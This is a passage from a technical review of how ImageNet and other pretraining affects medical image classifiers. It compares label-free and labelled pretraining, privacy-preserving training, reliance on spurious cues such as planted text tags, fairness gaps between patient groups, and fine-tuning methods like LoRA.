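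Which label-free method was used mattered more than whether labels were used at all. SwAV beat the network trained with labels on six of the seven tasks, while the second version of MoCo lost to it on six. On lung clots, the label-free networks scored from 89.2 to 95.7. That range may partly reflect how quickly each network adapts, since Hosseinzadeh Taher and colleagues fine-tuned for only one pass through the data on this task. SwAV, for example, adapted quickly on the 14 chest conditions, needing an average of 13 passes, compared with 34 for the network trained with labels.

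For outlining, they suggest that labels make a network concentrate on the small regions that identify an object, while label-free methods cover more of the image. This could explain why label-free methods scored about 2.5 points higher than labels on collapsed lungs, their largest gain on any task.

Three of the successful methods, SwAV, SeLa-v2 and DeepCluster-v2, also complicate the argument from the loss function, because they sort photographs into groups. DeepCluster-v2 pulls each photograph's features towards the centre of its group, much as neural collapse does with ImageNet's classes. Grouping images therefore doesn't in itself make features unsuitable for medicine. Groups based on visual similarity might preserve more useful detail than human categories. But all three methods also use several crops of each photograph, which could explain their success instead.

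Results from the other studies are mixed. Truong and colleagues found that SwAV and SimCLR each beat pretraining with labels in 11 of 12 combinations after fine-tuning. *Self-supervised learning for skin cancer diagnosis with limited training data* (2024) reports higher accuracy and F1 scores on skin lesions when ResNet50 started from Barlow Twins weights instead of weights trained with labels. But Palés Huix and colleagues found that a transformer had clearly higher recall on skin lesions when it was pretrained with labels than with DINO.

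Anton and colleagues also found a reversal in ResNet50. After fine-tuning, the labelled network scored 47.1% on the retinal photographs, ahead of all five label-free networks (36.5% to 45.6%). On CheXpert it scored 79.4%, behind only MoCo (80.0%). But they used one learning rate for every network and warn against drawing firm conclusions from these scores.

### Species instead of objects

As noted earlier, Hosseinzadeh Taher and colleagues found iNat2021, the species collection, better for outlining and ImageNet better for classification. The differences were small:

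| Task | ImageNet | iNat2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, outline | 67.93 ± 1.45 | 68.43 ± 0.92 |
| Lungs, outline | 98.19 ± 0.13 | 98.25 ± 0.07 |
| Retinal vessels, outline | 79.20 ± 0.34 | 79.33 ± 0.18 |
| 14 chest conditions | 81.70 ± 0.15 | 81.67 ± 0.19 |
| Five chest conditions | 87.10 ± 0.36 | 86.26 ± 0.69 |
| Tuberculosis | 95.62 ± 0.63 | 94.90 ± 0.69 |
| Lung clots | 94.73 ± 0.12 | 94.44 ± 0.23 |

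Pretraining on the smaller version of iNat2021 instead of ImageNet raised outlining scores by 0.33 points for collapsed lungs and 0.04 for vessels, and left the score for lungs unchanged. Neither gain exceeds the standard deviation of the ImageNet scores. This is weak evidence that finer labels help, especially since the photographs changed too.

### Photographs against chest X-rays

Jonske and colleagues compared pretraining on photographs with pretraining on CT slices, using the same label-free method for both. When the numbers of images were equal, the results differed by at most 0.4 points after full fine-tuning, although some gaps were much larger with frozen layers.

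In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared labels and images in a single study. They used ConvNeXt-Small, a convolutional network with 49.5 million weights, and five chest X-ray collections from four countries. The networks learned to detect four conditions and to recognise X-rays with no finding. Besides a random start, there were four pretrained versions:

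- ImageNet photographs with labels
- web photographs without labels, using DINOv3, a later version of DINO
- chest X-rays with labels, from a separate collection called MIMIC-CXR
- the same labelled chest X-rays, with privacy protection during pretraining

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues fine-tuned each version with and without privacy protection. They also trained on four collections at a time and tested on the fifth, to see how the networks would perform at a new institution. The average AUCs, multiplied by 100, were:

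| Pretraining | No privacy | Strictest privacy | Strictest privacy, new institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random start) | 63.9 | 52.1 | 51.0 |
| ImageNet, labels | 84.6 | 66.8 | 62.9 |
| Web photographs, no labels | 85.7 | 73.2 | 67.3 |
| Chest X-rays, labels | 87.1 | 82.1 | 76.5 |
| Chest X-rays, labels, private | 84.4 | 77.2 | 70.6 |

In training without privacy protection, replacing labelled ImageNet pretraining with DINOv3 raised the AUC by about one point, and replacing it with labelled chest X-rays raised it by about two and a half. Chest X-rays helped most on the smallest collection, from Vietnam, which had 12,000 training images. The AUC there was 88.5 with ImageNet, 90.2 with DINOv3 and 94.3 with chest X-rays. On a German intensive-care collection with 137,902 training images, DINOv3 and chest X-rays both reached 88.8, only 0.6 points above ImageNet.

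### Why privacy widens the gaps

Differential privacy limits how much any one image can affect the trained network. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by a single X-ray. A training method M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stricter privacy. With ε = 1, including one X-ray can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ, which was 0.000006 in this study.

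To do this, the training method calculates a separate gradient for each X-ray and shortens any that are longer than a fixed limit. With the study's limit of 4, it would halve a gradient of length 8. It then adds the gradients together, adds random noise, and uses the result to update the weights. Each update uses up part of the privacy budget, so the network gets a limited number of updates.

A network that already detects lung disease needs fewer changes, so it loses less performance when privacy is added. At the strictest privacy setting, the network pretrained on chest X-rays reached its best validation score after an average of 19 passes through the data, compared with 39 for the network pretrained on ImageNet. Its lead over the ImageNet network grew from about 2.5 points without privacy to 15.3 points at this setting.

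Training fewer weights also helps, because the method adds noise to the update of every trainable weight. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. This cut the number of trained weights from 49.5 million to about 2.2 million. The typical length of the noise grows with the square root of that number, so it fell by a factor of nearly five. In tests on two of the collections, LoRA raised AUC by an average of 10.0 points for networks pretrained on ImageNet and 2.6 for those pretrained on chest X-rays. Much of ImageNet's deficit under privacy therefore arose because noisy updates made it hard to adapt all the weights. However, the best ImageNet result was still 1.2 to 14.8 points below that of the fully fine-tuned chest X-ray network.

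When patients were grouped by sex or age, chest X-ray pretraining also worked best for the lowest-scoring group. At the strictest setting, that group's AUC averaged 78.2 with chest X-rays, 66.3 with DINOv3 and 61.3 with ImageNet. The pretrained networks had their lowest average scores in patients aged 70 and over.

### What else changed

The study's title says that the pretraining domain outweighs the training objective, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either one. DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion web images, more than a thousand times as many as ImageNet has, and its ConvNeXt weights came from training the network to imitate a transformer. Its advantage over ImageNet pretraining could come from the additional images or from the transformer, so we can't attribute it to the absence of labels.

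The chest X-ray network had an even more direct advantage because it had already learned to predict the target task's five labels. It also kept its final layer, while the ImageNet and DINOv3 networks received new ones. In seven of the 100 private runs, the best model came from the first pass, and all seven had started from chest X-ray weights. These networks could already do the task, so their lead reflects earlier training on the same labels as well as on similar images.

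The training settings differed too. When training with privacy, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues halved the learning rate for the chest X-ray networks. Without privacy, they trained every network for 20 passes at a constant rate of 0.00001. The network that started from random weights scored 51.5 on the Vietnamese collection, close to guessing, which suggests that this rate was too low for networks that needed to change a lot during training.

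The study also has no network pretrained on chest X-rays without labels, because no public ConvNeXt version existed. Without this fourth combination, it can't show whether labels have the same effect on X-rays as on photographs. Results from other networks are mixed. On CT, Li and colleagues found that a transformer pretrained on labelled outlines needed 512 annotated scans to match one pretrained without labels and fine-tuned on 1,024. But in Krones's experiments, a small transformer did better on chest X-rays after learning to fill in missing patches than after learning to predict disease labels.

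Pretraining on closely matched images also had limits at new institutions. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues held out the German intensive-care collection under strict privacy, ImageNet pretraining scored 67.4, chest X-ray pretraining 66.2 and DINOv3 61.7. The chest X-rays used for pretraining came from emergency patients, which may explain why they helped less in intensive care.

Anton and colleagues found similar limits with a DenseNet121 pretrained on chest X-rays, first with labels and then without. Its frozen features scored 77.3% on CheXpert, compared with 72.5% for those of a network pretrained on ImageNet, but its pretraining had included the CheXpert images. After fine-tuning, it scored 78.8% and the ImageNet network 79.6%. With 20 images per class, it did no better than the ImageNet network on a different set of chest X-rays and much worse on retinal photographs.

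### How the four predictions fare

If labels bias the network as the gradient suggests, the late layers should be affected most. Palés Huix and colleagues tested this indirectly by freezing more and more of each transformer before training the rest. Freezing the first eight blocks reduced performance only slightly, but freezing later blocks reduced it considerably, especially on skin lesions. They suggest that the late features had become too specialised for the pretraining task. However, the same happened in almost every network they tested, including DINOv2, which was trained without labels. Late layers seem to specialise whatever the task, so the drop isn't specific to ImageNet's categories.

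The second prediction was that changing the labels on the same photographs should change linear-probing scores. These studies compare training with and without labels, which is a related but weaker test. The results mostly fit the prediction, since label-free features usually did better when frozen. But SimCLR did worse than labelled pretraining in some comparisons, which shows that the learning method can have as large an effect as any label bias.

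Full fine-tuning should then shrink the differences, and in the matched transformers it even reversed them. The evidence from Truong and colleagues is less clear. With all the training images, SwAV's lead over pretraining with labels fell from 3.1 points to 0.2 on pneumonia, where scores were nearly perfect, but hardly changed on the other three tasks.

The differences should also last longer when there are few labelled scans. After fine-tuning, SwAV's lead on chest X-ray findings was 6.5 points with 20 images and 1.2 with 2,414. On pneumonia, it was 6.4 points with 50 images and 0.2 with 5,216. But on retinal images and lymph-node slides, the lead was smallest with the fewest images. Scores from so few images also vary widely. The labelled network's kappa had a standard deviation of about 0.1 after fine-tuning on 50 retinal images.

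The fourth prediction is that if pretraining with labels makes a network miss certain lesions, a network pretrained without labels should find some of them. Average scores can't test this, because two networks with the same AUC may miss lesions in different patients. A better test would be to count the lesions that only the label-free networks find, then check whether the pattern holds across several pretraining runs.

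### An experiment that changes only the labels

A cleaner experiment would change only the classes and keep the same photographs, network design, loss and training schedule. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) writes a dataset as a pair (X, Y) of images and labels, so in its notation only Y would change.

There is some reason to think the labels matter. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* found that networks pretrained on the most detailed labels of ImageNet-21k transferred better to standard ImageNet than networks pretrained on coarser labels. Its theoretical analysis shows that, under certain assumptions, a network learns only common or easy features from coarse labels but also learns rarer ones from fine labels. However, the paper also found that the pretraining labels need to align well with the target labels, and ImageNet's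 objects have no obvious connection to diseases.

Researchers could test this on ResNet50 with four sets of labels for ImageNet's photographs:

| Labels | Example |
|---|---|
| The original 1,000 classes | Two dog breeds are separate classes |
| 500 pairs of similar classes | The two breeds share a class |
| 500 random pairs | One breed shares a class with vases, the other with sandwiches |
| 1,000 groups based on texture and colour | Dogs with similar coats share a class with similar-looking rugs |

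Comparing the similar pairs with the random pairs would be especially informative, because both have 500 classes. Only the network trained on random pairs would have to tell the two breeds apart, because the similar pairs put them in the same class. If pretraining discards details that its labels don't require, the network trained on similar pairs should do worse on medical tasks that depend on fine detail. The groups based on texture and colour would test whether categories closer to the visual signs of disease work better than categories of everyday objects.

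Each set of labels would need several pretraining runs. Hosseinzadeh Taher and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning ten times but used one published set of weights for each method, so their standard deviations leave out the variation between pretraining runs. The experiment would also need linear probes at several depths, full fine-tuning with small and large medical datasets, and separately tuned learning rates. If results differed between the label sets by more than they varied between pretraining runs, that would be direct evidence of label bias.

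## Does ImageNet pretraining make models rely on irrelevant cues?

When researchers planted misleading cues in medical images, convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet usually relied on them more than networks pretrained on RadImageNet, although the two scored about equally on ordinary test images. ImageNet's class labels are probably not the main cause. In the fairest comparison, randomly initialized networks relied on the cues about as much as the ImageNet networks did. RadImageNet networks also became vulnerable to one kind of cue when researchers changed the pretraining images but not the labels.

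Shortcuts are easy to miss because they raise scores on ordinary test images. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a drain, a tube visible on the X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a DenseNet121 that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 in images with drains and 0.770 in images without drains, where patients may still need a diagnosis.

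### Planting a cue, then reversing it

Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Matters*, tested whether the choice of pretraining data affects this kind of reliance. They first sorted possible misleading cues, or confounders, into a taxonomy called MICCAT:

| Level | Type | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Demographic | Age, sex, race |
| Patient | Anatomical | Skin colour, breast density |
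| Environment | External | Pacemakers, chest tubes, text tags |
| Environment | Imaging | Noise, motion blur, scanner brand |

They tested four cues. The first was a small text tag near the upper left corner of the image. The second was denoising, which removes the finest detail. The third was the random noise that arises because an X-ray detector counts a limited number of photons. If the expected count is 20 million, as in their simulation, the actual count typically varies by about 4,500, or 0.02%. Both the denoising and the noise were too faint to see. The fourth cue was the patient's sex.

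Juodelyte and colleagues tested the first three cues by training networks to detect lung masses on 248 chest X-rays or 500 CT slices. For patient sex, they trained networks to detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, on 400 X-rays. They gave the cue to a proportion p of the positive training images, raising p in steps from 0 to 1. They then tested each network on images with the same pattern as in training and on images with the pattern reversed, where every negative image had the cue.

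On CT with the text tag, AUC on the reversed images fell from 0.84 to 0.02 with ImageNet weights and to 0.22 with RadImageNet weights. When the cue was denoising, AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.01 with ImageNet and from 0.83 to 0.60 with RadImageNet. Results on X-rays with these two cues were similar. On images with the original pattern, the two kinds of network scored about equally, and their scores rose as the cue became more common.

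A simple model helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose a lung mass adds m to the network's score, the cue adds c, and scores within each class follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On the reversed images,

AUC = Φ((m − c) / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUC above 0.5 means that the mass counted for more than the cue. Only the RadImageNet network with denoising passed that test. With the tag, the cue outweighed the mass by about 2.9σ in the ImageNet network and 1.1σ in the RadImageNet one. An AUC of 0.22 still means that the network ranked the healthy image above the diseased one in 78% of pairs, so RadImageNet reduced the failure without preventing it.

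The planted cues were also more reliable than real cues usually are. No negative training image had an artificial cue, so even at p = 0.1 every tagged image was positive. At p = 1 the tag and the mass predicted the label equally well, so nothing in the training data favoured the mass.

The difference was smaller for patient sex, a more realistic cue. When p was at least 0.1, RadImageNet's AUC on the reversed images was on average 0.12 higher than ImageNet's, with p-values between 0.008 and 0.032. On CT, RadImageNet networks relied on photon noise less than ImageNet networks did, but on X-rays both relied on it heavily. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that this is because RadImageNet contains no X-rays, where the noise looks like independent grains instead of the streaks seen on CT. Both kinds of network relied on the noise less when the cue was changed from noise versus no noise to more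 versus less noise.

They report similar results for all four convolutional designs they tested. They didn't test transformers.

### The keyboard explanation

Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that ImageNet networks detect text tags because letters help to identify some ImageNet classes, such as computer keyboards. In RadImageNet, letters have no consistent connection with any label, so a network trained on it learns to ignore them. If so, this would be a clear case of label bias, because the ImageNet network would have learned from an everyday category to detect a feature that is misleading on a scan.

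Some evidence from photographs supports the first half of the explanation. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) added strings of seven random characters to 998 ImageNet photographs and measured how well each class score in 20 pretrained networks distinguished the marked photographs from the originals. When the characters were Latin letters, the most sensitive classes included "web site" and "book jacket", which usually contain text.

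But the networks detected Chinese characters best of all, and the classes most sensitive to them, including "carton", "broom" and "apron", had no natural link to text. In GoogLeNet, an early ImageNet network, up to 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to Chinese characters. Bykov and colleagues attribute this to watermarks in the training photographs. A network doesn't need to read Chinese to recognize a broom, so the bias comes from the photographs in each class. Choosing different photographs might remove it without changing any category.

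The keyboard explanation also doesn't fit the other cues. Denoising adds no letters, yet it reduced the ImageNet network's AUC on reversed CT images to 0.01, slightly below the result with the tag. Patient sex is also unrelated to keyboards. A network may not even need a letter detector to detect the tag, since simple edge detectors could be enough to find a small mark that always appears in the same place.

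Juodelyte and colleagues didn't test the explanation by removing text-related classes from ImageNet and pretraining again. A simpler test would replace the tag with a shape that has the same size and contrast but no letters. If ImageNet networks relied on the shape as much as on the tag, text-related classes such as keyboards would be an unlikely cause.

Bykov and colleagues trained a new output layer on frozen DenseNet161 features to classify 256 kinds of object. Leaving out the 0.5% of features most sensitive to Chinese characters greatly reduced the classifier's reliance on those characters, and leaving out up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers didn't test this on medical images.

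### Does RadImageNet protect, or does ImageNet harm?

If training on ImageNet's labels made networks rely on irrelevant cues, networks trained from a random start, without ImageNet, should rely on them less. In *Source Matters*, randomly started networks seemed resistant to such cues on the X-ray lung-mass task, where only 30% of images were positive, but mainly because they tended to label every image negative. On CT, where the classes were balanced, their performance on reversed images fell about as much as that of the ImageNet networks.

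This suggests that RadImageNet pretraining gives some protection against relying on irrelevant cues, and that ImageNet pretraining mostly does not. ImageNet's labels could still introduce a small bias. ImageNet pretraining normally improves disease detection, which should make a network rely less on other cues. If the pretrained network relies on them as much as a randomly initialized one, a harmful label bias could have cancelled that benefit.

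The training method may also have contributed to RadImageNet's advantage. The RadImageNet networks trained for an average of 141 passes through the data and the ImageNet networks for 72, both at a learning rate of 0.00001. Juodelyte's thesis, *From Cats to CTs* (2024), repeats the earlier advice to use higher rates for RadImageNet. If RadImageNet networks adapt slowly at the lower rate, they may also have learned the cue slowly, and a higher rate might remove some of their protection against it. Tuning the rate separately for the ImageNet and RadImageNet networks would test this.

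### Fine detail in the pretraining images

Several of the same researchers then looked for an explanation in the images. Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging*, treated each image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry broad shading, and high-frequency waves carry fine grain and sharp edges. If F is the Fourier transform, which gives the strength and position of each wave, the total strength at frequency ω is

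PSD(ω) = ∫ |F(ω cos φ, ω sin φ)| dφ,

with the angle φ running through a full circle. Lu and colleagues applied this formula to the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how sensitive a network's answer is to small changes at each frequency.

The ImageNet network was more sensitive to middle and high frequencies, and the RadImageNet network to low frequencies. These differences largely persisted after fine-tuning. The planted cues, noise on CT and smoothing on knee MRI, also lay mainly in the middle and high frequencies. As in the earlier study, the ImageNet network did worse when the cue was reversed.

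Lu and colleagues then gave every frequency component in the RadImageNet images equal strength, which made fine detail more prominent, and pretrained a new network on the edited images. This network no longer neglected high frequencies, and it learned the shortcut during fine-tuning. The researchers also removed fine detail from the ImageNet photographs, and the network pretrained on those resisted the shortcut at least as well as the original RadImageNet network.

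The RadImageNet experiment is more informative than the ImageNet one because it changed the images but kept the same 165 labels, so the labels alone can't explain why RadImageNet networks resisted the cue. The ImageNet experiment changed both. Blurring the photographs hid the differences between similar classes, so Lu and colleagues merged all 1,000 classes into three: "living thing", "artifact" and "miscellaneous". Either the blurring or the coarser labels could have made the network more resistant.

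Categories may still affect which frequencies a network uses. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) examined networks trained on ten ImageNet classes and found that ResNet50 had strong frequency shortcuts for five of them, including airliners, zebras and container ships. But frequency can't fully explain the results for patient sex, which affects anatomy at many scales. Resistance to shortcuts also has a drawback if the disease shows up as fine detail, because a network that makes little use of high frequencies could miss small lesions.

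### Shortcuts learned after ImageNet

Whether a model relies on a shortcut also depends on how it is trained after ImageNet. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) assigned a symbol to each of five chest conditions and stamped symbols on 90% of their training X-rays. The symbols matched the patient's conditions on 90% of the stamped images. One ResNet50 learned to predict the conditions, while another learned to match each X-ray to its written report. The report-matching model started from ImageNet weights, and the other seems to have done so too.

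Palepu and Beam then fine-tuned both networks on about 2,200 unstamped X-rays and tested them on 234 others. The table gives their average AUCs:

| Training on stamped X-rays | No symbols in test | Correct symbols | Reversed symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting conditions | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Matching reports | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The two networks performed almost equally on unstamped images, but only the one trained on reports could still detect disease when the symbols were reversed. The network trained on labels had an AUC of 0.001 on reversed symbols, and fine-tuning it on unstamped images hardly helped. Medical labels can therefore encourage shortcuts too. Palepu and Beam suggest that reports discourage shortcuts because they describe the image in more detail than a yes-or-no label.

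*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* describes earlier work that used linear probes to find where irrelevant cues appear in a convolutional network. Noise spread over the whole image appeared in the early layers, and a small coloured square appeared in the later ones. This fits the results on frequency, because early layers change little during fine-tuning and could carry a preference for fine detail into the medical model. A text tag is more like the square, so reliance on it may depend more on the late layers, which fine-tuning changes most.

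Better fine-tuning data can counteract an inherited bias. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) reports that, on photographs of celebrities, changing the strength of a misleading correlation in the fine-tuning data from 20% to 30% nearly halved a network's inherited bias while preserving its performance. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) argues that pretraining can help a network extrapolate to new conditions but can't correct a bias in the fine-tuning data itself. For example, if every patient with a collapsed lung in the training set has a drain, pretraining can't supply the missing examples of collapsed lungs without drains.

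### Bone tumours at other hospitals

As noted earlier, RadImageNet gave the best bone tumour classifier on X-rays from other hospitals. For *Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis*, researchers used images from 471 patients at one centre to develop networks that separated benign tumours from intermediate and malignant ones. They tested the networks on 95 of those patients and on 1,867 from elsewhere:

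| Network | Pretraining | AUC, same centre | AUC, other centres | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.723 | 0.669 | 0.054 |
| ResNet50 | RadImageNet | 0.785 | 0.738 | 0.047 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 0.724 | 0.677 | 0.047 |
| InceptionV3 | RadImageNet | 0.774 | 0.703 | 0.071 |

RadImageNet's advantage at the other centres was statistically significant for both network designs, but its lead at the original centre was similar or larger. With RadImageNet, performance dropped slightly less between centres for ResNet50 but more for InceptionV3. The study is therefore evidence that RadImageNet gave better tumour classifiers, but it doesn't show that ImageNet networks were especially likely to fail in a new hospital.

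It also provides little evidence about shortcuts such as text tags, because the networks saw only a cropped box around each tumour, which would have excluded most marks elsewhere on the X-ray. The centres differed mainly in image contrast and in the mix of tumours. About 63% of patients at the original centre had intermediate or malignant tumours, compared with 23% at the others.

The researchers also shifted each box at random by up to 30%, 50 times per case, and the RadImageNet networks gave more stable results. This is useful because doctors won't always draw the box in the same place. Despite the higher AUC, at the chosen cut-offs ResNet50 detected fewer of the intermediate and malignant tumours at other centres with RadImageNet weights (57.2%) than with ImageNet weights (60.7%), though it also raised fewer false alarms.

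The study used an initial learning rate of 0.004, 400 times the rate in *Source Matters*. High rates seem to suit RadImageNet, so ImageNet might have done better with a lower one. Krones also found better results at outside hospitals after pretraining on chest X-rays, but did not compare ImageNet with RadImageNet.

RadImageNet networks are not more robust to every change. *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss* found that frozen RadImageNet features ranked last or nearly last on robustness to changes in image intensity, even though the same features did well on classification. Images from different hospitals often differ in intensity. A fine-tuned network might be more robust to these differences.

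Features learned through medical pretraining also contain information about the source hospital. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* cites a test of UNI, a network pretrained on tissue slides. A classifier could identify the source hospital from UNI's features with an AUC of 0.948. A method for removing hospital information reduced that AUC to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The review notes that the presence of hospital information doesn't prove a model uses it for diagnosis. Here, the model could evidently diagnose disease without most of it.

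Tests on real cues also require labels for those cues. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) used a public set of drain labels that covered only patients with collapsed lungs. The researchers had to train a separate network to identify drains in the other patients, and its mistakes could affect the result.

### Differences between groups of patients

A network can also serve some groups of patients worse than others. Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023), in *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, fine-tuned six pretrained networks on chest X-rays and measured the fairness gap, which is the difference in AUC between the best-served and worst-served groups. They then combined the three networks pretrained on photographs and, separately, the three pretrained on medical images. The table shows AUC multiplied by 100:

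| Combined networks | Overall AUC | Gap by sex | Gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 80.4 | 0.78 | 2.94 |
| Medical images | 81.6 | 1.39 | 3.12 |

The medical networks scored higher overall but had wider gaps by sex and race. The gap by race was only 0.18 points wider, so the result for sex is more convincing. All six networks did worse on women than on men. Khan and colleagues suggest that imbalances in the medical pretraining data contributed to the gaps. In one collection, 78% of patients were white and 7% were black. Fine-tuning on a more balanced dataset reduced the gaps but didn't eliminate them.

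The gap can widen without the worst-served group getting worse diagnoses. If overall AUC is roughly the average for men and women, the AUC for women was about 80.9 with networks pretrained on medical images and 80.0 with those pretrained on photographs. Medical pretraining would then have helped women, but helped men more. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also found that the worst-served group had its highest AUC after chest X-ray pretraining.

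Khan and colleagues' study can't show whether ImageNet's labels affect fairness, because two of the three networks pretrained on photographs had learned without labels and the third used the larger ImageNet-21k. The study also doesn't contradict the result for patient sex in *Source Matters*, which created a false link between sex and disease and then reversed it. Khan and colleagues instead measured how accurately networks diagnosed each group, and the gap between groups could come from shortcuts, harder cases in one group, or too few training examples.

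### When overfitting is mistaken for a shortcut

Some papers claim that ImageNet networks rely on irrelevant features without testing for it. Matas, Nogales and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overfitting in Medical Imaging*, cite research on shortcuts in ImageNet networks and then compare two versions of ConvNeXt-Tiny. One had ImageNet weights, and the other had learned to reconstruct skin images without labels. Both learned to sort skin lesions into three levels of urgency:

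| Final result | ImageNet | Skin images, no labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 87% | 65% |
| Validation accuracy | 75% | 65% |
| Training loss | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Validation loss | 0.100 | 0.110 |

Matas and colleagues acknowledge that the ImageNet network classified lesions better. But they suggest it may have done so by overfitting to features with no clinical relevance, and conclude that the other network generalises better. Their main evidence is the gap between the ImageNet network's training and validation results.

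That gap suggests some overfitting, meaning the network had learned details of the training images that didn't help with new ones, but it doesn't show what those details were. The ImageNet network also had higher accuracy and lower loss on the validation images, and those results are a better guide to generalisation than the gap. The other network may have had almost no gap because it had learned too little to overfit.

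Matas and colleagues also emphasise that validation loss fell by 33% in the network pretrained on skin images and by only 17% in the ImageNet network. Working back from these falls gives starting losses of about 0.165 and 0.120. The skin-pretrained network therefore improved more partly because it started with a higher loss, and its loss remained higher than the ImageNet network's.

The researchers noticed one shortcut early in the project. Networks trained on a single dataset could identify an image's source instead of focusing on the lesion, so they combined their hospital's images with a public collection. But they didn't measure whether ImageNet weights worsened this problem or test either network at an outside hospital.

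## Which ways of fine-tuning reduce the mismatch?

Ideally, fine-tuning would keep the edge and texture detectors that help on scans and replace the features tied to ImageNet's classes. No method does this best on every dataset. For ResNet50 and DenseNet121, the safest choice is usually to train the new output layer first and then the whole network, although the gain over ordinary full fine-tuning is small. Freezing all the pretrained layers usually lowers accuracy. Low-rank adaptation, which trains small additions to frozen weights, has outperformed full fine-tuning on several small datasets but done worse on large sets of chest X-rays.

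### What each procedure does to the features

Linear probing leaves the pretrained features unchanged, along with any label bias in them. Full fine-tuning can change all of these features, but with few scans it can also overfit or lose useful ones. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2024) tested both methods and six alternatives in *Comparison of fine-tuning strategies for transfer learning in medical image classification*.

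The simplest alternative is to train only the output layer for some passes through the data, then unfreeze everything. Two others unfreeze the network one block at a time, either from the last block down, which changes the most class-specific features first, or from the first block up, which starts with the general ones. A team working down can also stop partway and keep the lower blocks frozen, as Rahman and Bagci did with dental X-rays.

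Two more methods train every layer but penalise movement away from the ImageNet weights. The version called L²-SP adds this to the loss:

α Σ (w − w₀)² + β Σ u²,

where w₀ is the pretrained value of a weight w, the u are the new output layer's weights, and α and β set the strength of the penalties. L¹-SP uses absolute values instead of squares. The penalty protects useful features and biased ones equally.

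The last method, Auto-RGN, gives each layer a learning rate proportional to the length of its gradient divided by the length of its weight vector. A layer with a gradient of length 1 and weights of length 10 has a ratio of 0.1. A layer with lengths of 2 and 100 has a ratio of 0.02, so its learning rate is a fifth as high. A cruder version sets lower rates for the early layers.

A more drastic option is to keep the early layers and give the late ones new random weights, which removes the class-specific features altogether. Raghu and colleagues' slimmed network performed no worse with this method on a large retinal dataset, but a small dataset may not be enough to train the new layers.

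### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a layer's weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses

W + BA.

If the layer has d inputs and k outputs, A has r rows and d columns, and B has k rows and r columns. The rank r is a small number the researcher chooses. Training adjusts r(d + k) weights instead of dk. For example, a common transformer layer has 768 inputs and 2,304 outputs, so it has 1,769,472 weights. With r = 8, LoRA trains 8 × (768 + 2,304) = 24,576 weights, about 1.4% as many. Across twelve such layers, it trains about 0.3 million weights.

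B normally starts at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly as it did after pretraining. The update can change the layer's output in at most r independent directions, so it can't rewrite every inherited feature. It can still cancel individual inherited features, because the next layer receives only the sum of the original output and the update's output. After training, BA can be added into W, so the finished network runs no slower than the original.

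### Re-estimating batch normalisation

ResNet50 and DenseNet121 rescale each channel with batch normalisation:

output = γ (x − μ) / σ + δ.

Training determines γ and δ, while μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the training images. Re-estimation passes medical images through the network and replaces the stored μ and σ with values computed from those images. It needs no labels and doesn't change any of the trained weights.

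Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on photographs, but 0.2 and 0.05 on scans. A healthy scan gives 0.20 and one with a lesion gives 0.25. With γ = 1 and δ = 0, normalizing with the ImageNet statistics turns these into −1.5 and −1.25. The next step sets negative values to zero, which erases the difference. With the scans' own statistics, the values are 0 and 1, so the difference remains.

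Full fine-tuning updates these statistics during training, so re-estimating them separately matters mainly for frozen layers. Even in frozen layers, the statistics may change by accident, because freezing the weights in PyTorch doesn't stop the updates unless the programmer also switches the layer to evaluation mode. Most transformers and ConvNeXt networks use layer normalisation, which calculates its statistics from each image, so they have nothing to re-estimate. Raghu and colleagues found that ImageNet's stored values slowed training, which is indirect evidence for re-estimating them on medical images. Davila and colleagues didn't test re-estimation separately.

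### Can full fine-tuning spoil good features?

A new output layer starts with random weights, so the first updates to the layers below it are partly arbitrary. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that these updates can damage good features, and that the damage shows up mainly on unfamiliar images.

Their proof uses a network with two linear layers. The lower layer M turns an image x into features Mx, and the output layer v turns these into a prediction, v · Mx. If y is the correct answer, the gradient of the squared error with respect to M is

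2 (v · Mx − y) v xᵀ.

Every update to M is built from the training images, so M's response to an input at right angles to all of them never changes. The output layer adjusts to the features that did change, so it fits the unchanged ones badly.

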